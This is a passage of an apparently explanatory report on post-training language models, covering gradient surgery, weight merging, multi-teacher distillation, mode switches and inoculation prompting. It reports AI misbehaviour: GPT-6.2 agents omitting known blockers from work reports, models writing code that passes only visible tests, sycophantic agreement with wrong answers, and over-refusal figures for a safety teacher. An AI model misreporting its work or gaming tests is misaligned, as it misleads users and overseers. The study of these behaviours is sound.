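In the earlier example with two weights, $g_{chat} = (1, 0)$ and $g_{agent} = (-0.5, 1)$. Their dot product is −0.5 and the squared length of $g_{chat}$ is 1, so the new agent gradient is

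$$(-0.5, 1) - (-0.5)(1, 0) = (0, 1)$$

As before, an agent step in this direction raises the chat loss by 0.10 instead of 0.15, and all of that 0.10 comes from curvature.

The full method also projects the chat gradient, which becomes (0.8, 0.4), and adds the two projected gradients to get (0.8, 1.4). Ordinary mixed training uses (0.5, 1). With the same learning rate, ordinary mixing would raise the chat loss by 0.05 and surgery by about 0.12. Surgery does worse here because it takes a longer step along the second weight, where the chat loss curves sharply. The example exaggerates the curvature, but it shows that removing conflict between gradients doesn't guarantee less damage.

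Cai and colleagues apply the projection to each module separately, such as the attention or feed-forward part of one layer. If the dot product is −0.5 in one module and +0.6 in another, the total is +0.1, so the whole-model method would detect no conflict, while the per-module method would correct the first module and leave the second alone. One badly conflicting module can also make the total negative, causing the whole-model method to alter compatible gradients in other modules.

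| Training on math and chat | Qwen, math | Qwen, chat | Llama, math | Llama, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixing | 58.9 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 23.4 |
| Surgery on the whole model | 58.7 | 49.4 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| Surgery on each module | 60.0 | 50.6 | 33.5 | 32.8 |

Both kinds of gradient surgery improved chat considerably. The calculation takes only about 163 seconds of a 30-hour run, but it requires keeping a separate gradient for each task in memory.

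The gains are less general than they look from the averages. Nearly 90% of Qwen's improvement in chat came from AlpacaEval, one of the three benchmarks, where its score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. When Cai and colleagues included their other tests, module-level surgery averaged only 0.1 points higher than whole-model surgery for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. When they added instruction following to the training mixture, Qwen's chat score reached 49.3 with ordinary mixing and 48.2 with module-level surgery, so the surgery was no longer necessary for chat.

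Lin and colleagues later tested the module-level method on four subjects and got mixed results:

| Method | 30B model, chat | 30B model, average | 8B model, chat | 8B model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixed RL | 0.690 | 0.430 | 0.628 | 0.351 |
| With KL penalty | 0.727 | 0.431 | 0.680 | 0.370 |
| Module-level surgery | 0.663 | 0.456 | 0.640 | 0.327 |
| OSOL | 0.700 | 0.482 | 0.672 | 0.374 |

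Surgery raised the larger model's overall average but lowered its chat score. The smaller model's average fell, mostly because its code score dropped from 0.212 to 0.088, but its chat score rose. Lin and colleagues' own method, OSOL, gives one subject extra weight at each step and discourages updates that reverse what the previous step did to individual tokens. It had the best average on both models, though the simple KL penalty did better on chat. These results fit the team's earlier finding that the angle between gradients predicts damage poorly.

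### Training experts and merging their weights

Developers can avoid interference during training by training a separate copy of the model on each task, starting from the same checkpoint, and then combining the weights. Averaging the weights is the simplest method, but it dilutes what each copy learned. With five copies, a change that only one of them made shrinks to a fifth of its size.

Task arithmetic adds the changes together instead:

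$$\theta_{merged} = \theta_0 + \sum_k \lambda_k(\theta_k - \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the shared starting point, $\theta_k$ is expert $k$, and $\lambda_k$ sets how much of that expert's change to keep. Another method, Ties-merging, drops small changes and resolves conflicts where experts change a weight in opposite directions. If an agent expert raised a weight by 0.4 and a chat expert lowered it by 0.1, Ties-merging would keep the increase and ignore the decrease, which could suit the agent task but lose something needed for chat.

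*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares merging with mixed RL on math, coding, science, instruction following and agent tasks. All the models started from the same SFT version of Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Method | Average of nine benchmarks | GPU hours after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 48.0 | – |
| Mixed RL | 61.2 | 10,051 |
| Five experts, simple average | 53.7 | 15,779 |
| Five experts, Ties-merging | 61.0 | 15,779 |
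| Five experts, distilled into one model | 61.6 | 17,230 |

Mixing did about as well as the best merging methods and used much less computation. With the same number of RL steps, mixing scored about 4 points higher. Training on the five subjects together evidently caused little lasting interference in this recipe.

RL on only agent tasks raised the agent expert's scores on all nine benchmarks, including IFEval from 79.5 to 81.3. Merging the agent expert with the instruction-following expert did little harm. IFEval rose from 90.9 to 92.7, IFBench fell from 59.5 to 58.8, and the agent score was slightly higher than the agent expert's.

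Mixed RL did make the model worse at judging whether its own reasoning had led to a correct answer, which the nine benchmarks didn't show. When each model read its own reasoning and judged it this way, the average score was 83.3 after SFT, 82.3 after weight merging and 58.1 after mixed RL. The agent expert scored highest, at 91.1.

None of the nine benchmarks tests open-ended chat, where merging can fail badly. When Cai and colleagues averaged the weights of math and chat versions of Qwen, the merged model scored 59.6 in math but only 6.9 in chat, compared with 47.9 for the chat-only model. The merged model's chat score is an average that includes −24.8 for creative writing, on a scale that starts at zero. Even if the minus sign is a misprint, the chat average would be only 23.4. Better merging methods might have preserved more of the chat ability, but the study tried only simple averaging.

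Merging also did worse than mixing for some coding tasks, even though the merged experts were closely related. Chen, Ye and colleagues (*ASTOR*, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict program inputs and outputs, write code, write tests and describe code changes. The merged model solved 40.0% of code-writing problems on the first attempt, compared with 47.4% after ordinary mixed training and 50.4% for the code-writing expert.

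### Distilling several teachers into one model

In on-policy distillation, described earlier, the developer uses the experts as teachers for a student model instead of combining the experts' weights.

The teacher can be an older version of the student. Thinking Machines used the original Qwen3-8B this way to repair the model it had trained on company documents. The model's IFEval score rose from 79% to 83%, close to the original 85%, and its score on the documents rose from 36% to 41%. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the training of the open model GLM-5 addresses the same kind of forgetting between RL stages.

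Other developers train a separate teacher for each subject. RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* traces this approach to MiMo Flash V2, and notes that DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each use more than ten teachers. It gives the cost and conflicts of multi-subject RL as one reason for the change. A developer can also retrain one teacher without retraining the others.

Reflection used only two teachers for Beam, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. It trained the agentic teacher on coding, math, search and tool use, and the alignment teacher on conversation, safety, instruction following and factual honesty. Both went through SFT and then RL.

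The teachers started from the same midtrained checkpoint, and about 58% of the alignment teacher's SFT examples also appeared in the agentic teacher's data. Reflection found that this overlap made the later distillation faster. The teachers also used the same formats and reasoned in similar ways, which probably helped because a student can't easily match two teachers that respond very differently to the same text.

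The student also started from the midtrained checkpoint. Reflection first trained it with SFT on both teachers' data and on examples the teachers had written. This alone didn't recover the full performance of both teachers, so Reflection then used on-policy distillation. In each training step, the student made eight attempts at each of 512 tasks. The chosen teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token in those attempts, and the student received no other reward.

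The loss is the average reverse KL divergence between the student and the teacher:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{v}\pi_S(v\mid c_t)\,\ln\frac{\pi_S(v\mid c_t)}{\pi_T(v\mid c_t)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens the student is learning from, $c_t$ is all the text before token $t$, $v$ is a possible next token, and $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. The divergence is called reverse because the average uses the student's probabilities rather than the teacher's, so the loss is high when the student often picks tokens the teacher would rarely pick.

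Take the first word of an answer about basil. Suppose the student is equally likely to begin with "Cause" or "It's", while the alignment teacher gives "Cause" 5% and "It's" 95%. The divergence is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.05} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.95} \approx 0.83$$

If the student lowers "Cause" to 10%, the divergence drops to about 0.02. The divergence therefore corrects the student's manner directly, which a test of whether the advice was right would not do.

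### Which teacher handles which task

Reflection chose the teacher according to the kind of task:

| Task | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Math, science, coding, terminal work and search | 100% | 0% |
| Tool use that mainly needs reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| Mixed tool use | 60% | 40% |
| Instruction following | 50% | 50% |
| Long documents and questions about them | 50% | 50% |
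| Conversation, factual calibration, identity and safety | 0% | 100% |

For shared tasks, the training program picked a teacher at random for each attempt. With a 50–50 split, each teacher would on average get four of the eight attempts at a task.

Sharing a task blends the teachers in a particular way. If the student sees both equally often in the same context, the loss is lowest when its probability for each token is proportional to the geometric mean of theirs:

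$$\pi_S(v) \propto \sqrt{\pi_{agentic}(v)\,\pi_{alignment}(v)}$$

Suppose one teacher would start a bulleted list 20% of the time and the other 0.1%. An ordinary average would be about 10%, but the ideal student would start one only 1.6% of the time. A habit that one teacher strongly avoids should therefore become rare on shared tasks. This calculation assumes the student can match the blend exactly, which a real model may not do.

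On conversation tasks, the student learned only from the alignment teacher, so nothing in that training directly encouraged it to talk like an agent. But coding and search tasks trained the same weights, so they could still change chat indirectly. Giving conversation its own teacher should reduce this risk, but distillation doesn't remove it, as shown by the customer-service failures that Kong and colleagues found.

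### How well Beam's student matched its teachers

The student came close to the agentic teacher on most agent and reasoning tests, and beat the alignment teacher on several others:

| Benchmark | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 77.7 | – | 80.1 |
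| AIME 2026 (math) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 36.1 | – | 35.2 |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | – | 26.0 | 35.1 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |

The largest loss was 3.2 points on DeepSWE. On τ³ Banking, which needs both conversation and tool use, the student scored 9 points higher than the alignment teacher, probably because the agentic teacher helped train it on similar tasks. On AA-Omniscience, the student matched the alignment teacher, while the agentic teacher scored much lower.

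The comparison has no row for ordinary conversation. The finished Beam scored well in Reflection's chat arena, but Reflection doesn't give the alignment teacher's score for comparison. Distillation could therefore have caused a small loss of warmth or a return of needless questions without the results showing it. Reflection also gives no results for a version of Beam trained on everything together, so we can't tell whether the two-teacher method avoided damage that mixing would have caused.

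Reflection tracked safety throughout the process. The alignment teacher's RL included five harmful requests for every harmless one. After RL, the teacher refused or redirected 8.3% more harmful requests than the SFT checkpoint did, but answered 10.5% fewer harmless ones. During distillation, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and answers to harmless ones rose by 9.9%. All four figures are relative changes.

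Taken together, they leave the student about 3.5% better than the SFT checkpoint at refusing harmful requests and 1.6% worse at answering harmless ones:

$$1.083 \times 0.956 \approx 1.035, \qquad 0.895 \times 1.099 \approx 0.984$$

Distillation therefore lost over half of the teacher's gain in refusals but removed most of the teacher's excess caution. Reflection reports the same pattern in earlier versions. The result helps users with harmless requests, but it also means the student didn't fully copy the alignment teacher, even though that teacher handled all the safety tasks. Training on the other tasks may have made the student more willing to comply, or the student may have matched its teacher imperfectly. Reflection doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

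### Testing for a split model

A student model with two teacher models could learn to imitate one or the other depending on how the prompt looks. Reflection calls this "split-braining". Some of it is desirable, since an agent report and a chat reply should read differently. It becomes a problem if the model reasons well only when the prompt looks like a reasoning task, or considers the user's wishes only when it looks like chat.

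To test for this, Reflection put difficult reasoning problems inside conversational prompts. The student solved them without a significant drop in performance, so it could still use what the agentic teacher had taught it in a conversational setting.

The alignment teacher's behaviour was harder to bring out. While writing the test prompts, Reflection found that models sometimes ignored small changes, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger signs of a conversational setting to behave as the alignment teacher had taught. Reflection concludes that some features of the agentic teacher's prompts are "relatively deeply ingrained", but does not report how often models ignored the small changes.

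This suggests that the model could still reply as an agent would when a conversation contains a hard problem. The test doesn't show whether the same happens with easy questions, or whether a few leftover signs of agent work are enough to cause it.

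## Using prompts, modes and separate models to keep behaviours apart

Beam's student model sometimes dropped its agent habits only when there were strong signs that it was in a conversation. A developer can rely less on the model to infer which behaviour fits by telling it which to use, or by using separate weights for each.

### A personal question in a coding session

Suppose a programmer has spent an hour with a coding agent, repairing a payment form before a release. Nine of the ten tests now pass. Then the programmer writes:

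> My dad went into hospital this morning and I can't concentrate. Should I tell my manager, or just push through?

A good reply is warm and direct, and might mention that only one test still fails, so a colleague could take over with a short note. A status report would be a poor reply, and so would general sympathy from a model with no information about the session. The good reply combines the manner of chat with a useful fact from the agent work, which is a problem for any method that keeps the two apart.

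| Method | What selects the manner | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt or output style | Instructions at the start of the context | Extra tokens in every request, and upkeep |
| Mode switch | A setting, or a flag in the message | Training in both modes, and a choice for the user |
| Adapter | Small added weights, loaded for one kind of task | Reprocessing the session after a swap |
| Router | A classifier that reads the request | Requests sent to the wrong model |
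| Separate models | The product the person opened | Training, running and repairing two models |
| Inoculation prompting | An instruction used only during training | Finding wording that works |

### Instructions and prompt patches

A system prompt can set a model's manner across a whole product. An output style sets it for one user, who chooses a ready-made set of instructions from a menu, as users did with ChatGPT's Nerdy personality.

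In the example, the coding agent's system prompt probably asks for brief reports, and that instruction still applies when the user asks about the hospital. The developer could add a one-sentence exception for personal messages, but would have to anticipate the need for it. Even then, the hour of code and test output in the context may make the reply read like a report.

Developers also use system prompts to patch faults that training left behind, such as the instruction in Codex against mentioning goblins. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex with a copy of GPT-5.5's instructions from which every line that mentions goblins has been deleted. The weights are the same either way, so anyone could measure the instruction's effect by giving both versions the same tasks and counting how often each mentions creatures.

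OpenAI added new instructions to Codex to address a more serious fault in GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. For instance, an agent might not mention that a file it needed was missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new instructions substantially reduce the omissions.

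The patch applies only in Codex, but Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that the models were released at the same time in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API, which developers use to build their own products. Those developers would presumably need to write similar instructions themselves. The fault could also matter to the programmer in the example, since a kind reply that left out the failing test would be bad advice about whether to go home.

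Patches cost little to run. Sending a 500-token instruction with each of 100 requests adds 50,000 input tokens, which cost 40 cents at the price Rojas gives for GPT-6.2 Astra ($8 per million), before any discount for repeated text.

Maintaining these prompts is harder, because a newer model may no longer have the habit a prompt was written to correct. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2 Astra describes the model as more concise by default and suggests that developers revisit prompts telling it to be concise, as Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. An instruction that corrected a wordier model could make this one curt. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* similarly warns that AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions for coding agents, can fill the context with text the model no longer needs.

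### Qwen3's mode switch

A mode switch uses a cue that the developer has deliberately trained the model to respond to. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025, could either reason at length before answering (thinking mode) or answer directly (non-thinking mode). Qwen's documentation recommends thinking mode for logic, math and coding, and non-thinking mode for general chat. This split roughly matches the one between agent work and conversation, although the switch controls reasoning rather than tone.

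The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the model learned to switch between reasoning first and answering directly. The Qwen team took a model that already reasoned and used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train it on examples with and without reasoning. Examples with reasoning had the flag "/think" in the user or system message, while those without had "/no_think" and an empty block where the reasoning would go. Some examples with reasoning had no flag, which made reasoning the default.

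Software can make the same switch without a flag. As *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains, a setting places the empty block at the start of the reply, and the model continues from there as it did in training. Only the larger flagship models went through the full procedure. The smaller ones learned both modes from them through SFT and on-policy distillation.

The programmer could type "/no_think" before the question about the hospital to turn off the model's default reasoning, but few people would think of it on such a morning. The flag is also not an instruction to be warm, and it leaves the coding session in the context. A switch trained to change the model's manner could do better, if the SFT examples included personal questions in the middle of agent work.

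Once Qwen3 could answer with full reasoning or none, it could also answer from reasoning that had been cut short, though Qwen hadn't trained this ability directly. A model with trained modes for chat and agent work might likewise blend them when the cues are mixed. The programmer might then get either a warm answer that mentions the failing test or a status report with a kind first line.

### Adapters and routers

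An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form, the model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $W$ is one of the original weight matrices and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices that the adapter adds. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$.

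If all the agent training goes into an adapter, unloading it restores the chat model exactly, so neither interference nor spread can affect ordinary chat. This protection ends when the adapter is loaded, as the coding adapter is when the programmer asks the question. Unloading it for one reply is possible, but the model would normally have to process the whole session again, because its stored intermediate results were calculated with the adapter. Restricting the adapter to thin matrices may also limit how much it can learn.

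A router decides which model or adapter gets each request. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. A router that chose between a chat model and an agent model would probably classify the hospital question as conversation. But the chat model can mention the failing test only if it also receives the coding session, and those 60 minutes of agent work may then affect its style. A reply such as "OK, do that" could be harder to route, because the router needs the earlier messages to tell whether "that" means writing a note for a colleague or drafting a message to the manager.

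Even a fairly accurate router can send the agent model a lot of conversation. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 requests are chat and 100 are agent tasks, and the router is right 95% of the time on both:

| Request | Sent to the chat model | Sent to the agent model |
|---|---|---|
| **Chat** | 855 | 45 |
| **Agent task** | 5 | 95 |

About a third of the requests that reach the agent model (45 of 140) are chat, so it still needs decent conversational defaults. In a coding product, where chat is rare, the more common mistake could be sending agent work to the chat model.

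### Separate models, and the return to one

Qwen abandoned its switch after about three months. In July 2025, VentureBeat reported that Qwen had decided to "stop using hybrid thinking mode" and train separate Instruct and Thinking models to improve quality. Alibaba also released Qwen3-Coder, which learned through RL to solve tasks over many turns of tool use, according to *Qwen3's Agentic Advance* from DeepLearning.AI.

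VentureBeat described the new Instruct model as following instructions more closely. That compares it with the previous release, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from dropping the switch. A separate reasoning model also wasn't better at everything. In *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, Willison (2025) found that the Thinking model drew a worse pelican on a bicycle than its Instruct counterpart did, though one drawing is weak evidence.

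Switchable modes have since returned, despite the quality problem that led to the split. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of how models that combine both modes respond, tests several of the later Qwen3.5 models and Qwen3.7-Max with thinking on and off. Qwen3.5-4B got different results in the two modes on every measure, so one set of weights can evidently produce quite distinct ways of responding.

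OpenAI also moved from separate models towards shared ones. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex were coding models released alongside the general line. By April 2026 Codex could run GPT-5.5, a general model, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol each served both conversation and coding. OpenAI distinguishes these two by difficulty and price, presenting Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the cheaper one for everyday work.

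These reversals are weak evidence about conversational defaults. A company may combine its models because running several is expensive, which was one of Qwen's reasons for building the switch. It may also want coding skill in its general model and accept some change in how that model responds in conversation.

Using separate models protects chat users from the effects of agent training, because the model they use never receives it. This doesn't help programmers who talk to the coding model, which may have had the least conversational training of all. Qwen 3 Coder, for instance, never asked about vague tasks in the tests described earlier.

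A combined model can at least do both jobs at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model can ask a question in Codex and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The model could presumably also answer the question about the hospital while the last test ran.

### Requesting the habit during training

Inoculation prompting, used in the earlier experiment with Spanish answers and capital letters, works during training and doesn't require switching modes afterwards. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples that show it, then leaves the request out when people use the model.

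In that experiment, the two habits always appeared together, whereas agent and chat examples are usually separate parts of one training mixture. Another experiment by Tan and colleagues is closer to that arrangement. They trained GPT-4.1 on math answers, half in Spanish and half in French. On unrelated prompts, the model then used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French. Adding the equivalent instruction to the French half had the opposite effect.

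A developer could try the same with agent transcripts, adding "Write terse status reports" to those examples but not to the chat examples. Ideally, the model would keep its chat manner by default, and the developer could put the instruction back wherever terse reports were useful. None of these experiments tested this.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the same method independently, in a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, and tested it in four settings. They also measured how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, and compared this with how well it worked as an inoculation:

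| Training data | Wanted behaviour | Unwanted behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | Correct code | Code that passes only the visible test | 0.57 |
| Math problems | Correct answers | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.57 |
| Restaurant reviews | Accurate ratings | Higher ratings whenever a review mentions ambiance | 0.90 |
| Replies on Reddit | Persuasive arguments | Abuse | 0.69 |

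The programming figure is for Mixtral, a model already trained to follow instructions. The correlations let developers choose an instruction by comparing candidates before any training. For terse reports, they would choose the wording that makes the starting model tersest. This didn't work with a base version of Qwen2, because the candidate instructions had no effect on it before training, yet some of them still inoculated it.

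Wichers and colleagues also compared inoculation with a patch, an instruction against the behaviour that they added only after training. In the programming experiment with Qwen2, every inoculation instruction they tried beat the patch. In the math experiment, the best of seven patches reduced agreement with wrong answers only slightly. These results are compatible with OpenAI's more successful patch for GPT-6.2, since Wichers and colleagues used small models, which probably followed instructions less well.

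In Tan and colleagues' experiment with insecure code, an instruction that closely resembled a successful one but didn't mention the flaws had no effect. This adds to the evidence that the effect depends on what the prompt requests, not only on the prompt changing between training and use.

An instruction's effectiveness can depend on its exact wording. In the math experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Inoculating data that didn't contain the unwanted behaviour did little harm, although instruction following got worse after training on the Reddit replies.

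All of these experiments used SFT. In the RL experiments described earlier, prompts that permitted cheating had mixed results.

Misbehaviour suppressed by inoculation can also return under some prompts. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious, and the instruction prevented most of the broader misbehaviour. The prompt "You write insecure code" could still trigger that misbehaviour later, although they hadn't used it in training and it called only for insecure code.

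Kwon and colleagues found that such returns are more likely when the model's internal state resembles its state during training. The programmer's question is therefore a hard case for inoculation. After an hour of tool calls, the model might answer tersely without being told to, even if it would be friendly in a new conversation.

### Weak cues and overly strong ones

A habit can spread beyond its cue, as when goblin mentions increased without the Nerdy prompt. A wanted behaviour can also become so dependent on a cue that it disappears without it. For example, an agent might learn to admit unfinished work under its coding prompt but still gloss over gaps in chat. Inoculation can cause a milder version of this problem. When Tan and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against Spanish, it also learned the wanted habit of writing in capital letters less well, though a Qwen model didn't have this problem.

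The same measurement can detect both failures. A researcher gives the checkpoints from before and after training the same everyday requests, once with the coding prompt and once without it, and calculates

$$\text{carry-over} = \frac{\text{change without the cue}}{\text{change with the cue}}$$

For a habit that belongs only in agent work, carry-over should be close to 0. For a behaviour that is welcome everywhere, it should be close to 1. In this invented example, the model has both problems:

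| Behaviour | With the coding prompt | Without it | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes in status lines | 10% → 90% | 2% → 42% | 0.5 |
| Admits that part of a request is unfinished | 50% → 90% | 50% → 54% | 0.1 |

The status lines have spread to chat, but most of the gain in candour has not. A stronger cue to distinguish agent work from chat would help keep status lines out of chat, but it could also reduce candour there further. The developer might therefore do better to add chat examples that reward admitting unfinished work.

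The ratio is unreliable when training barely changes the behaviour under the cue, and it can understate the spread of rare habits. In the earlier example, goblin mentions became about five times as common both with and without the Nerdy prompt, yet the ratio would be only about 0.01. For rare habits, researchers should also compare the relative increases.

The requests without the cue should include some that resemble agent work, such as a question about a pasted error message, to check whether the cue is too weak. They should also include some that look like casual conversation but need the wanted behaviour, as in Reflection's test for split-braining, to check whether it is too strong.

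For mixed requests, the researcher can ask the hospital question in three settings: a new chat, a chat with the coding prompt but no history, and the end of a real coding session. If the reply turns terse in the second setting, the prompt is the cause and a developer can edit it. If it turns terse only in the third, the preceding session is the cause, and the developer will probably need training examples in which someone changes the subject halfway through the work.
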